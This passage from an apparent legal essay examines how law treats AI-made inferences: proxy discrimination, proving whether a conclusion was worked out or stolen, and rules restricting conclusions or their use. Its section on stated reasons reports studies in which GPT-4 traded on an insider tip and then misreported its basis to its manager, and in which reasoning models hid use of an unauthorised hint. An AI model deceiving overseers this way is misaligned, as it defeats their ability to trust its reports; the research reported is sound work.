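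In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics*, a 2015 case from Georgia, somebody had been leaving faeces around a warehouse, and the company compared DNA from the faeces with cheek swabs from two workers. The test could not predict illness, and it cleared both men, but the judge held that GINA covered it. The Act may not cover an accurate prediction of disease made without DNA, even though it covers a DNA test with no medical meaning.

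A worker who lost a job because of such a prediction could not easily rely on disparate impact either. GINA expressly rules out claims based on the disparate impact of genetic information, and it provides no remedy for unintended proxies, the kind AI is most likely to find.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Three bank regulators soon changed how they supervise lenders, as Hinshaw & Culbertson's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* describes.

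Several departments then removed disparate impact from their rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department did so in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported a similar change in June, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported another in July. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a final rule from the health department.

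In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also decided to stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

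The most ambitious step came in employment law in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal results without regard to their likely intent. In its view, disparate impact should be used only to identify practices that probably involve intentional discrimination.

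The office mainly worries that employers will use race to avoid being sued. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven held a promotion exam for firefighters and threw out the results because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. The office adds that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so a broad rule puts most employers at risk.

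This interpretation would leave very little protection against proxies that a model finds by itself. The Office of Legal Counsel says an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A model trained to predict job performance will nearly always meet that standard, because predicting performance is its purpose. Nobody intended to use the proxy, so there may be no hidden motive to expose. The rule would still apply to crude pretexts, but Prince and Schwarcz are concerned with discrimination that is both unintended and profitable.

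The opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts. Crowell & Moring points out that workers can still sue employers under Title VII for disparate impact. The EEOC has moved to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines, and the National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026. Doing so would remove the agency's four-fifths benchmark, but the three steps that Congress enacted would remain.

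Similarly, the housing department proposed to delete its disparate impact regulation, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims, as Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* notes. At the state level, Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* mentions new rules in New Jersey and Massachusetts's settlement with a student lender it accused of using AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

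### Hiring software in court

The best-known American case about AI and hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

His applications show how much a form can reveal without asking about race or age. His CV listed a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and a graduation date is a good clue to age. He also alleges that some employers used personality tests that can identify people with depression or anxiety.

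In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. In 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. In June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. The case would have been much weaker if Mobley had needed to prove intent.

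Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The second ban would catch an employer who copied the old practice of redlining. It is less clear whether an employer uses a zip code "as a proxy" if a model gives it weight for reasons nobody has examined. Prince and Schwarcz also predict that a model denied the obvious proxies will rely on less obvious ones. The ban on discriminatory effects is therefore likely to matter more than the ban on zip codes as a proxy.

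### Electricity meters in Bulgaria

Under European law, an apparently neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The leading case on neighbourhoods is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (C-83/14, 2015). CHEZ, an electricity company, normally fixed its meters about 1.7 metres from the ground. In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them six or seven metres up on poles, where customers could not easily read them. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district but was not Roma, complained that the practice was discriminatory.

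The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. If CHEZ had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to ethnic origin, the practice was direct discrimination, the closest European equivalent of disparate treatment. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, and the Bulgarian court had to decide whether CHEZ could have prevented tampering in a less harmful way.

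CHEZ could harm the people who lived in the district without knowing any customer's ethnicity. A company that used the postcode software in Europe would face the same questions if groups A and B were ethnic groups, and showing that the postcode predicted something useful would not be enough to win. EU law bans ethnic discrimination in housing, goods and services as well as at work, but its bans on discrimination by age, religion, disability and sexual orientation mostly cover employment.

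### Testing for bias without the trait

A company can't calculate approval rates for each group unless it knows who belongs to which. If it deletes the trait to avoid disparate treatment, it loses the evidence it needs to detect disparate impact. Prince and Schwarcz therefore suggest allowing, or even requiring, firms to collect data on protected traits.

The same data could help remove a proxy. The car insurer could train its model with sex included, discover that shopping at the clothing store adds nothing to the prediction, and then set prices as if every customer had the average mix of sexes. Everyone would pay $900, but the insurer would have to use sex while building the model to keep it out of the prices.

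Companies that don't have data on a protected trait may have to infer it to test for discrimination. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other traits, but does not require them to ask customers about their race. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator published a draft rule that would have required life insurers to estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, compare approval rates by race, and investigate further if the rates differed by at least five percentage points.

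Estimates of this kind can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a tester guesses each applicant's group correctly 70% of the time in the postcode example, with errors unrelated to approval. The approval rates would appear to be 54.8% for group A and 45.2% for group B. Group B's rate would appear to be 82% of group A's, so the company would pass the four-fifths test even though the true figure is 61%.

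Guesses about group membership can also exaggerate a disparity. If the tester assumes that everyone in postcode 1 belongs to group A and everyone in postcode 2 to group B, he will be right 80% of the time. But he will compare approval rates of 70% and 30%, and conclude that group B's rate is only 43% of group A's. This guess is more accurate than the earlier one, but it exaggerates the disparity because it relies on postcode, as the software does.

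In Europe the test may break data protection law, because even an inferred ethnicity is sensitive data under the GDPR. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other companies and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar permission for other AI systems.

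The exception permits testing. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to look for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination but does not define a method. A separate part of the Act bans some systems that infer race from biometric data.

American policy is moving towards collecting less data. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the annual reports in which employers summarise the race and sex of their staff. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that both sides in discrimination cases can use this information, and that some state laws may still require employers to collect it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* argues that plaintiffs are best placed to find less discriminatory algorithms, but only if they can get testing data.

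A company that finds a gap must decide what it can lawfully do about it. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a company that stopped using postcodes because they held back group B might be discriminating against group A. *Ricci* does not go that far. New Haven discarded the results after firefighters had studied for and taken the exam, and the Court said that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. A company that compares several models before using any on real applicants is therefore in a safer position than one that changes the results afterwards.

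## How can anyone prove whether a conclusion was worked out or taken?

Suppose a fund buys the food company's shares the day before the company announces its takeover, and a rival starts drying fruit by the company's secret process. Both say an AI model inferred the information from public documents. If that is true, they have probably done nothing wrong, but if they bribed an employee, they have broken the law. As models improve, knowing a company's well-kept secret becomes weaker evidence of having stolen it, so proving how someone reached a conclusion matters more.

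Courts dealt with this problem long before AI, mostly in criminal cases where police or prosecutors had learned something they were not allowed to use.

### Facts with two possible sources

The rule in *Silverthorne* against using the results of an illegal search does not cover a fact that police also learned lawfully. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents had forced their way into a Boston warehouse without a warrant, seen burlap-wrapped bales and left. About eight hours after breaking in, they obtained a warrant without mentioning the earlier entry and seized 270 bales of marijuana.

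The Court held by four votes to three that the bales were admissible if the warrant was an independent source. The warrant would not be independent if the agents' discovery had influenced the magistrate or prompted the agents to seek it. The trial judge had not decided whether the agents would have applied for a warrant without the discovery, so the Court sent the case back. It added that judges need not believe officers' assurances on this point if the facts make them implausible.

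These rules bind the government, not private investors, but the reasoning about what prompted the warrant is useful for AI. Suppose the fund hears about the takeover from a banker and then asks a model to study the food company using only public documents. None of the facts in the model's analysis come from the tip, but the fund asked about that company because of the tip. By the reasoning in *Murray*, the analysis is not an independent source.

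In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court also allowed evidence that police would inevitably have found. A murder suspect led police to a child's body after they questioned him in breach of his right to a lawyer. Two hundred volunteers were already searching the area in a planned grid, and one team was two and a half miles from the body when officers called off the search. According to testimony, the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to find it.

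After stealing the drying process, the rival could easily fabricate a similar argument by running a model on public documents and showing that it finds the same answer. But in *Nix* the search had begun before the police obtained the suspect's statements, and trade secret law has no equivalent defence.

### The witnesses who watched television

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. Under a federal statute, the government can override the refusal by granting immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this statute in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), but held that once a defendant shows that he testified under immunity, prosecutors must prove that their evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

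Justice Marshall, who dissented, thought this would not protect witnesses enough. Only the prosecutors could trace how a lead had passed through their office, so a witness would struggle to contradict them. Even an honest prosecutor could not be certain that none of hundreds of employees had used the testimony.

The case of Oliver North shows how hard the burden can be to meet. North had worked for the National Security Council, which advises the president. In July 1987 he testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran, for six days on live television. Before the broadcasts, prosecutors recorded what their witnesses knew, which they called "canning" the testimony, according to the Independent Counsel's report, *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*. District Judge Hilton's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* describes how staff had to switch off broadcasts about the testimony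 and record the source of every new lead on a form.

A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989. The D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside in *United States v. Oliver L. North* because the trial judge had not held a full hearing on whether the immunised testimony had influenced other witnesses. The judge had accepted that many of them had probably refreshed their memories from it, but thought this did not matter if they told the truth. The appeals court disagreed and required prosecutors to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecutors decided this would be too difficult and dropped the case.

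North was also a witness against his former superior, John Poindexter, who had testified to Congress under immunity too. North claimed he could no longer separate his own memories from what he had heard Poindexter say. The trial judge thought he was lying to help Poindexter, but the appeals court still reversed Poindexter's convictions. The court required proof that his immunized testimony had not influenced witnesses' thinking, even in ways they could not consciously explain.

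A model trained on a confidential file is like a witness who watched the broadcasts, because nobody can easily tell what it learned from the file and what it learned elsewhere. If an analyst records a conclusion before anyone opens the file, that record is similar to canned testimony.

Prosecutors can sometimes meet the burden, as a trial court found they had after a three-day hearing in *United States v. Romano*. The D.C. Circuit (2011) later considered a manslaughter case against Blackwater security guards in which important witnesses had read news reports about the guards' compelled statements. It held that the trial judge should have separated the tainted parts of the evidence from the rest instead of rejecting witnesses' entire testimony.

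### Clean rooms

Software companies sometimes create proof of independence in advance with a clean room. One team studies a program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification. Compaq recreated the start-up software of IBM's personal computers this way, according to the blog post *License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026). The method works because copyright law is partly a source rule, which restricts copying but allows someone to create the same thing independently.

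In 2026 programmers argued about whether an AI model could replace the second team, after a dispute over chardet, a widely used program that detects how text is encoded. Its licence, the LGPL, requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who maintains chardet, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite it in about five days and released the result under the more permissive MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code and so had not used a clean room (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

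Blanchard published a detailed account in reply, describing when Claude had read the old code. He started with an empty folder and told Claude not to look at the existing program. But he also directed it to a few old files, mostly his own work. Claude's subagents, the helpers it assigns to smaller tasks, read a 567-line file without being told to. Claude had also seen chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old program from memory, it explained the design in detail, with some mistakes. He calls his process "an approximation, not the real thing".

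His strongest evidence is about timing and similarity. Claude had finished the main detection engine two days before its subagents read the long file. A plagiarism checker found an average similarity of only 0.04% between the new version and the one before it, with a maximum of only 1.3%. The maximum matters because averages can mislead. For the previous update, the same tool gave an average of 3.3%, although as much as 80% of one version matched the other.

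But low similarity does not prove independence. Corbet notes that a translation of chardet into another programming language would look very different but would still derive from the original. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, sides with Blanchard in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). He sees no basis for requiring the old licence because, as far as he knows, nobody has identified protected material that survives in the new code.

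By October 2026, Brandon Thomas had reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate seven Adobe applications. His project describes them as clean-room versions based on public specifications and the observed behavior of Adobe's software. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know how much of the code Claude generated.

A clean-room claim is much harder to make when the developer starts from leaked code. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of code for its programming tool Claude Code. Within hours, a developer used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the core in another programming language. Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore* reports that Anthropic sent takedown notices for direct copies but not for the rewrite. The lack of a notice does not show that the rewrite was lawful.

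### Deleting the model

If a company trains a model on data it had no right to use and then deletes only the data, the company still has what the model learned. The FTC has therefore required several companies to delete models as well. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

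This remedy applies the reasoning of *Silverthorne* to software. It avoids the hardest question of proof, because the FTC does not need to trace a particular answer to the tainted data if it can show that the company trained the model on that data. But most of these orders came from settlements, so courts have had little opportunity to decide the remedy's limits.

Deletion can also be far too severe. Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model on a billion documents, of which it stole 1,000. Deleting the model would destroy everything the company gained from the other 999,999,000. A narrower order could require the company to remove only the influence of the stolen documents, but someone would have to measure that influence. Neither order would undo trades that customers had already made using the model's answers, or affect other models trained on those answers.

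### Tracing an answer to its training data

A model's weights don't record which documents shaped which answer. Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* notes that this makes it harder to prove that a trading firm "used" inside information. A model may also retain patterns from that information months later, when it is out of date.

In principle, researchers could measure a document's effect by training the model twice, once with the document and once without it, and comparing how likely each version is to give the answer:

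effect = ln P(answer, trained with the document) − ln P(answer, trained without it)

Retraining a large model for every suspicious document would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate each document's effect. One method, influence functions, calculates how the answer's probability would change if a document counted slightly more in training. Anthropic researchers applied it in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

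*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes how Google researchers traced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers through a very large body of training text. The documents that most influenced an answer often did not state the relevant fact, and an older text search method was better at finding the documents that did. An investigator who searched the training text and found a stolen memo containing the answer would therefore not have shown that the memo produced it.

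OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It can search trillions of words or word fragments in seconds. But it can miss a source that the model has paraphrased, and a match does not prove that the model relied on that document. It also requires access to the training data, which most leading AI companies keep private.

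A fact is harder to trace when it has several sources. Suppose the training data contain a stolen memo and three lawful articles that reveal the same thing. Removing any one of them might change nothing, because the model could still learn the fact from the other three. Each document would then seem to have no effect, even though the model needed at least one of them to learn the fact. A court would still have to decide whether the articles were independent of the memo.

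It is much easier to record what a model reads while it performs a task. Blanchard could list the files Claude had opened because he had transcripts of its sessions. Dates can also help, because a model whose training ended in March cannot have memorised a takeover plan written in June. If its session records show that it read only public documents, it probably inferred the takeover.

### Why a stated reason proves little

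An investigator could ask the model how it reached its conclusion, but the answer may be false. In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader for an invented firm. The researchers told GPT-4 that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading, then put it under pressure to make money and gave it a tip about a merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then told its manager that it had relied on market information, which its private reasoning contradicted. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* cites the experiment as a reason for financial firms to adopt specific rules for AI.

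Models newer than GPT-4 write out much more of their reasoning, but that reasoning can be incomplete too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions. One hint was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this hint in 41% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek's R1 in only 19%.

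Training could make this problem worse. If a bank penalised its trading model for mentioning inside information, the model might learn to trade on the information without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Rerunning the model several times without the suspicious document usually gives better evidence than the model's explanation of how it reached its conclusion. If it recommends the same trade every time, it probably did not need the document. But this test works only for documents the model read during the task, since nobody can easily remove what it learned in training.

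### The AI alibi

A person can also use a model's analysis to hide that they acted on a tip. *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, published in February 2026 by the lawyers Axelrod and Engelmyer, describes a trader who receives inside information about a company, asks an AI model about its shares, and gets a detailed argument for buying them. If prosecutors charge her, she can say that she relied on the model.

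Traders could already create a similar excuse with Google searches, as Axelrod and Engelmyer acknowledge, but AI makes it much easier to produce a convincing one. They think such an excuse could create reasonable doubt, especially in courts that apply a use test rather than a possession test. But defendants including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam have argued unsuccessfully that they had assembled a lawful mosaic of information.

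A favourable analysis is poor evidence unless the court can see everything else the trader asked. Suppose a model recommends buying 40% of the shares people ask about. If she asks five times in different ways, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one recommendation to buy is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The full record might hurt her defence by showing that she asked about only one company, an hour after her friend at its bank called, and kept asking until she got the answer she wanted.

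### Who should have to prove it?

Courts could require the trader to prove that she did not use the tip. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), a civil case, a federal appeals court said that an insider who trades while possessing inside information raises a "strong inference" that she used it, which she can rebut with evidence that she did not. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply this inference in a criminal case the same year, because American criminal law restricts such presumptions against defendants.

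The best argument for shifting the burden of proof to the trader and her firm is that they control the records, as prosecutors did in *Kastigar*. Without those records, a regulator may be unable to find out what the firm's model read. But honest researchers do not always keep complete records, and the North case collapsed even though prosecutors had taken elaborate precautions.

Suppose a regulator investigates 1,000 traders who made well-timed trades, 50 of them using tips and 950 using honest research. If every trader has to prove her innocence and 80% of the honest ones can document their work, 190 honest traders will fail. Now suppose the regulator must first show that a trader probably received inside information, and it does so for 40 of the tipped traders and, mistakenly, for 10 of the honest ones. Only these traders must then prove their innocence, so just two honest traders will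 fail for lack of records, but 10 tipped traders will never have to explain their trades.

Requiring proof of exposure first is therefore much fairer to researchers. The burden shifted similarly in *Adler*, where the SEC first had to show possession, and in *Kastigar*, where the defendant first had to show that he had testified under immunity.

General-purpose models make this compromise harder to apply because they have been exposed to so much. If Claude's training on chardet were enough to shift the burden, programmers who used Claude might have to prove that their work was independent of almost any public code. Requiring evidence of access to the particular secret, such as a confidential file in the model's session records or training data, would be more reasonable. The food company would then need to find out what its rival's model had read, probably through a court order.

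## Which laws restrict the conclusion or its use instead?

Courts that apply a source rule have to find out how someone learned a fact, and the records that would show this are often missing. Conclusion rules and use rules avoid this problem because they apply whether someone worked out the fact or stole it. Lawmakers have passed few conclusion rules, partly because it is hard to suppress a conclusion that other people can reach. Use rules are more practical because they regulate acts that outsiders can sometimes observe, such as charging a price. But these rules often have wide exceptions, and American courts may strike some down as limits on free speech.

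### Secret from birth

American officials can usually classify information only if the government produced, owns or controls it, so a private analyst's estimate of a missile's range, based on published photographs, is not classified.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified them. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or how. The government therefore treats a new weapon design as secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret".

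The Act punishes people for sharing such data, not for thinking of it, if they intend to harm the United States or help another country, or have reason to believe that sharing it will do so. The government can also ask a court to stop them beforehand.

It did so in 1979, against The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had written an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the explanation together from published material, tours of government facilities and interviews. The government argued that the article contained restricted data even if every part of it came from a public source.

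Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner. He temporarily banned publication, reasoning that wrongly banning the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine was appealing, a researcher found a weapons report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the design in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16, 1979, and the government dropped the case the next day. The Progressive published Morland's article that November. The appeals court never ruled, so it is still unsettled whether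 Congress can restrict a design that a private person works out from public sources.

The lawsuit also gave readers a reason to think that Morland was right, so a government that tries to suppress a correct guess may confirm it. Suppose the government would sue over 90% of correct designs but only 10% of wrong ones. For a reader who had put the chance that Morland was right at 20%, the lawsuit would have raised it to 69% (from odds of 1:4 to 9:4).

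### The Nth Country Experiment

The government already had evidence that outsiders could design a nuclear weapon. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began paying physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from publicly available literature. When they needed a test result, they described the test and laboratory staff told them what would have happened.

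Three physicists took part, one of them as a replacement for another. They spent about three person-years on the project over two and a half years. The laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible, although the published summary is heavily redacted. The government classified the physicists' work, even though they had started from open sources.

The experiment suggests that secrecy about a design can delay a determined country but probably cannot stop it. Delay still has some value, since three years of skilled work is a serious obstacle for a small group. The physicists also had help from the laboratory that an outsider would lack, and they produced only a design. To build a bomb, a country would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is much harder to obtain than published information and easier for inspectors to track. Suppressing a conclusion matters much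 less when governments can control something else that people need to act on it.

Governments can also withhold the details from which a secret could be inferred. In secrecy law, the mosaic theory lets officials keep back a harmless detail because an adversary could combine it with others. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had worked on a secret research programme, partly because knowledgeable readers could have deduced from them who the researchers were. The theory limits only what the government must release, so people may still reason from whatever is already public. A judge who cannot see the other details has to take the government's word that they exist, and the legal scholar David Pozen warned in 2005 that courts can rarely test mosaic claims.

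### Profiles of French judges

French law restricts conclusions about the country's judges. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty used published rulings to compare how often individual judges rejected foreigners' appeals against orders to leave France, and reported very large differences.

A French law of March 23, 2019 forbids reusing the identities of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they do their jobs. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiling judges could expose them to pressure or help litigants choose a favourable court.

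The rulings are still public, and a lawyer who has appeared before a judge 50 times may tell clients what to expect. The ban therefore protects experienced lawyers' advantage over people who would have to count the rulings. It also prevents researchers from naming a judge whose record suggests bias, though they can compare courts. No prosecutions appear to have been reported, so it is unclear who would be breaking the law if someone asked a general AI model how a named judge usually rules.

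### Inferences that the EU's AI Act bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans practices that the EU considers unacceptable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law in the world to set such limits on AI. Three of the bans concern inferences about people.

| What the system infers | When the ban applies | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | At work or in education, from biometric data such as faces and voices | Medical or safety reasons |
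| Race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | When the system categorises individuals from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data sets, including some police uses |
| The risk that a person will commit a crime | When the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |

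Each of these bans also depends on how the system reaches its conclusion, so none is a pure conclusion rule. An employer may not use software that infers from a worker's face that she is angry. The ban does not cover a manager who sees that she is angry, and according to the Commission's guidelines it does not cover software that infers anger from the wording of her emails. None of the three bans covers a shop that infers a pregnancy from purchases, because the shop uses no biometric data and health is not on the list.

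The Act explains its ban on inferring emotions partly by citing scientific doubts about whether such systems work, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. That reason would weaken if the systems became reliable. The Act also cites the power that employers and schools have over the people they monitor, and that reason would still apply.

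The ban on predicting crime from profiles also has a statistical justification. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, of whom 1,000 commit a minor offence. Police arrest 400 of the offenders in the first district but only 200 in the second, because they patrol it less. A model trained on these arrests would rate residents of the first district as twice as likely to offend, and new arrest figures would seem to confirm this. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that arrest records reflect surveillance as well as offending.

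There is little enforcement to judge the bans by. They have applied since February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing them have applied only since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In May 2026, member states were still designating enforcement authorities. Most of the countries consulted saw no need to change the list yet because they had little practical experience. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of global turnover, according to the compliance company Modulos, but there appear to be no reported fines under these three bans.

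Data protection law already covers some of the same systems. In 2022 Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, for using software that analysed customers' emotions in recorded calls.

### Using personal data to set prices

A Maryland law that took effect on October 1, 2026 restricts how sellers use personal data. Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and delivery services may not use it to charge a customer more for food that is exempt from sales tax, which includes most groceries. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) explains that this applies whether the seller collected the data or bought it. A shop may still infer that a customer is pregnant, but it may not use that inference to charge her more for cereal.

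The law has nine exceptions, including temporary discounts, loyalty programmes, subscriptions and prices offered to customers in exchange for their agreement to provide data. These exceptions make the law fairly easy to avoid. If a box of cereal costs $5, the shop may not charge the pregnant customer $6. But it could raise the shelf price to $6 and send $1 coupons to the loyalty programme members its model predicts would otherwise shop elsewhere. If the model predicts that she will buy the cereal anyway, she gets no coupon and pays $6.

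It is also unclear whether Maryland's law covers inferences from public information, because its definition of personal data excludes publicly available information. If a shop infers from a customer's public posts that she is rich, it could argue that it used only public data. She could reply that the conclusion is linked to her name and was never public.

The law is clearer about traits such as race and sex. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 895* defines "protected class data" to include information that identifies such a trait "by implication", alone or in combination. Shops may not use this data to deny a customer an advantage that others get. A postcode could therefore count if, combined with other details, it revealed a customer's race.

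Only the state can enforce the law. It must first give a shop 45 days to stop, and it cannot act if the shop stops in that time. Otherwise the fine is up to $10,000 for each violation, or $25,000 for a repeated one. A shop might therefore charge unlawful prices until the state notices, then stop and pay no fine.

Other governments are passing similar rules. On November 12, 2026, New York's City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). Seattle, New Jersey and Connecticut also have bans. There is limited public evidence of how common the practice is. The council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. In October the FTC ordered nine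 companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices.

Outsiders can sometimes check prices without seeing the model. Smalley describes a reporter who changed his browser's location and found that hotel sites charged customers in San Francisco more than customers in Phoenix for the same New York rooms. This kind of test is easy to run, but it does not show why the prices differ, and Maryland's law allows differences based on local costs or demand.

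### The free speech objection

The main American precedent on free speech is the Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs. Data companies turned the records into reports, which drug companies used to decide how to sell to each doctor. Vermont restricted the sale and use of the records for marketing.

The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, had upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire as limits on conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc*. But six Supreme Court justices voted to strike down Vermont's law. Justice Kennedy wrote that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech", according to the Free Speech Center's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)*. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out particular content and speakers, since other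 people could still use the same records for other purposes. It suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions would be easier to defend.

This is a difficulty for use rules, which allow most uses of a fact and forbid one or two. The narrower a rule is, the more it may resemble Vermont's. A broader rule would be more consistent but would stop more research and reporting. The best reply is that Vermont restricted information that helped salespeople persuade doctors, whereas rejecting an applicant or charging a higher price is not mainly speech.

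A recent decision weakens that reply. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law that barred landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from certain software. She held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. Devlin, a lawyer, thinks personalised pricing laws are now open to challenge too (*A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, 2026).

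The decision is weak authority so far. Caproni called it a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she thought the software company only "marginally" likely to win. New York has asked her to reconsider. Maryland's law may be easier to defend, since it restricts the price a shop charges, not what software may recommend.

Requiring companies to disclose a practice is less restrictive than banning it. Another New York law makes retailers tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed a free speech challenge to it in October 2025, according to MLex's *New York defends AI pricing transparency law* (2025), and the retailers appealed. But customers who see the disclosure still don't know what the algorithm inferred about them.

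### A right to reasonable inferences

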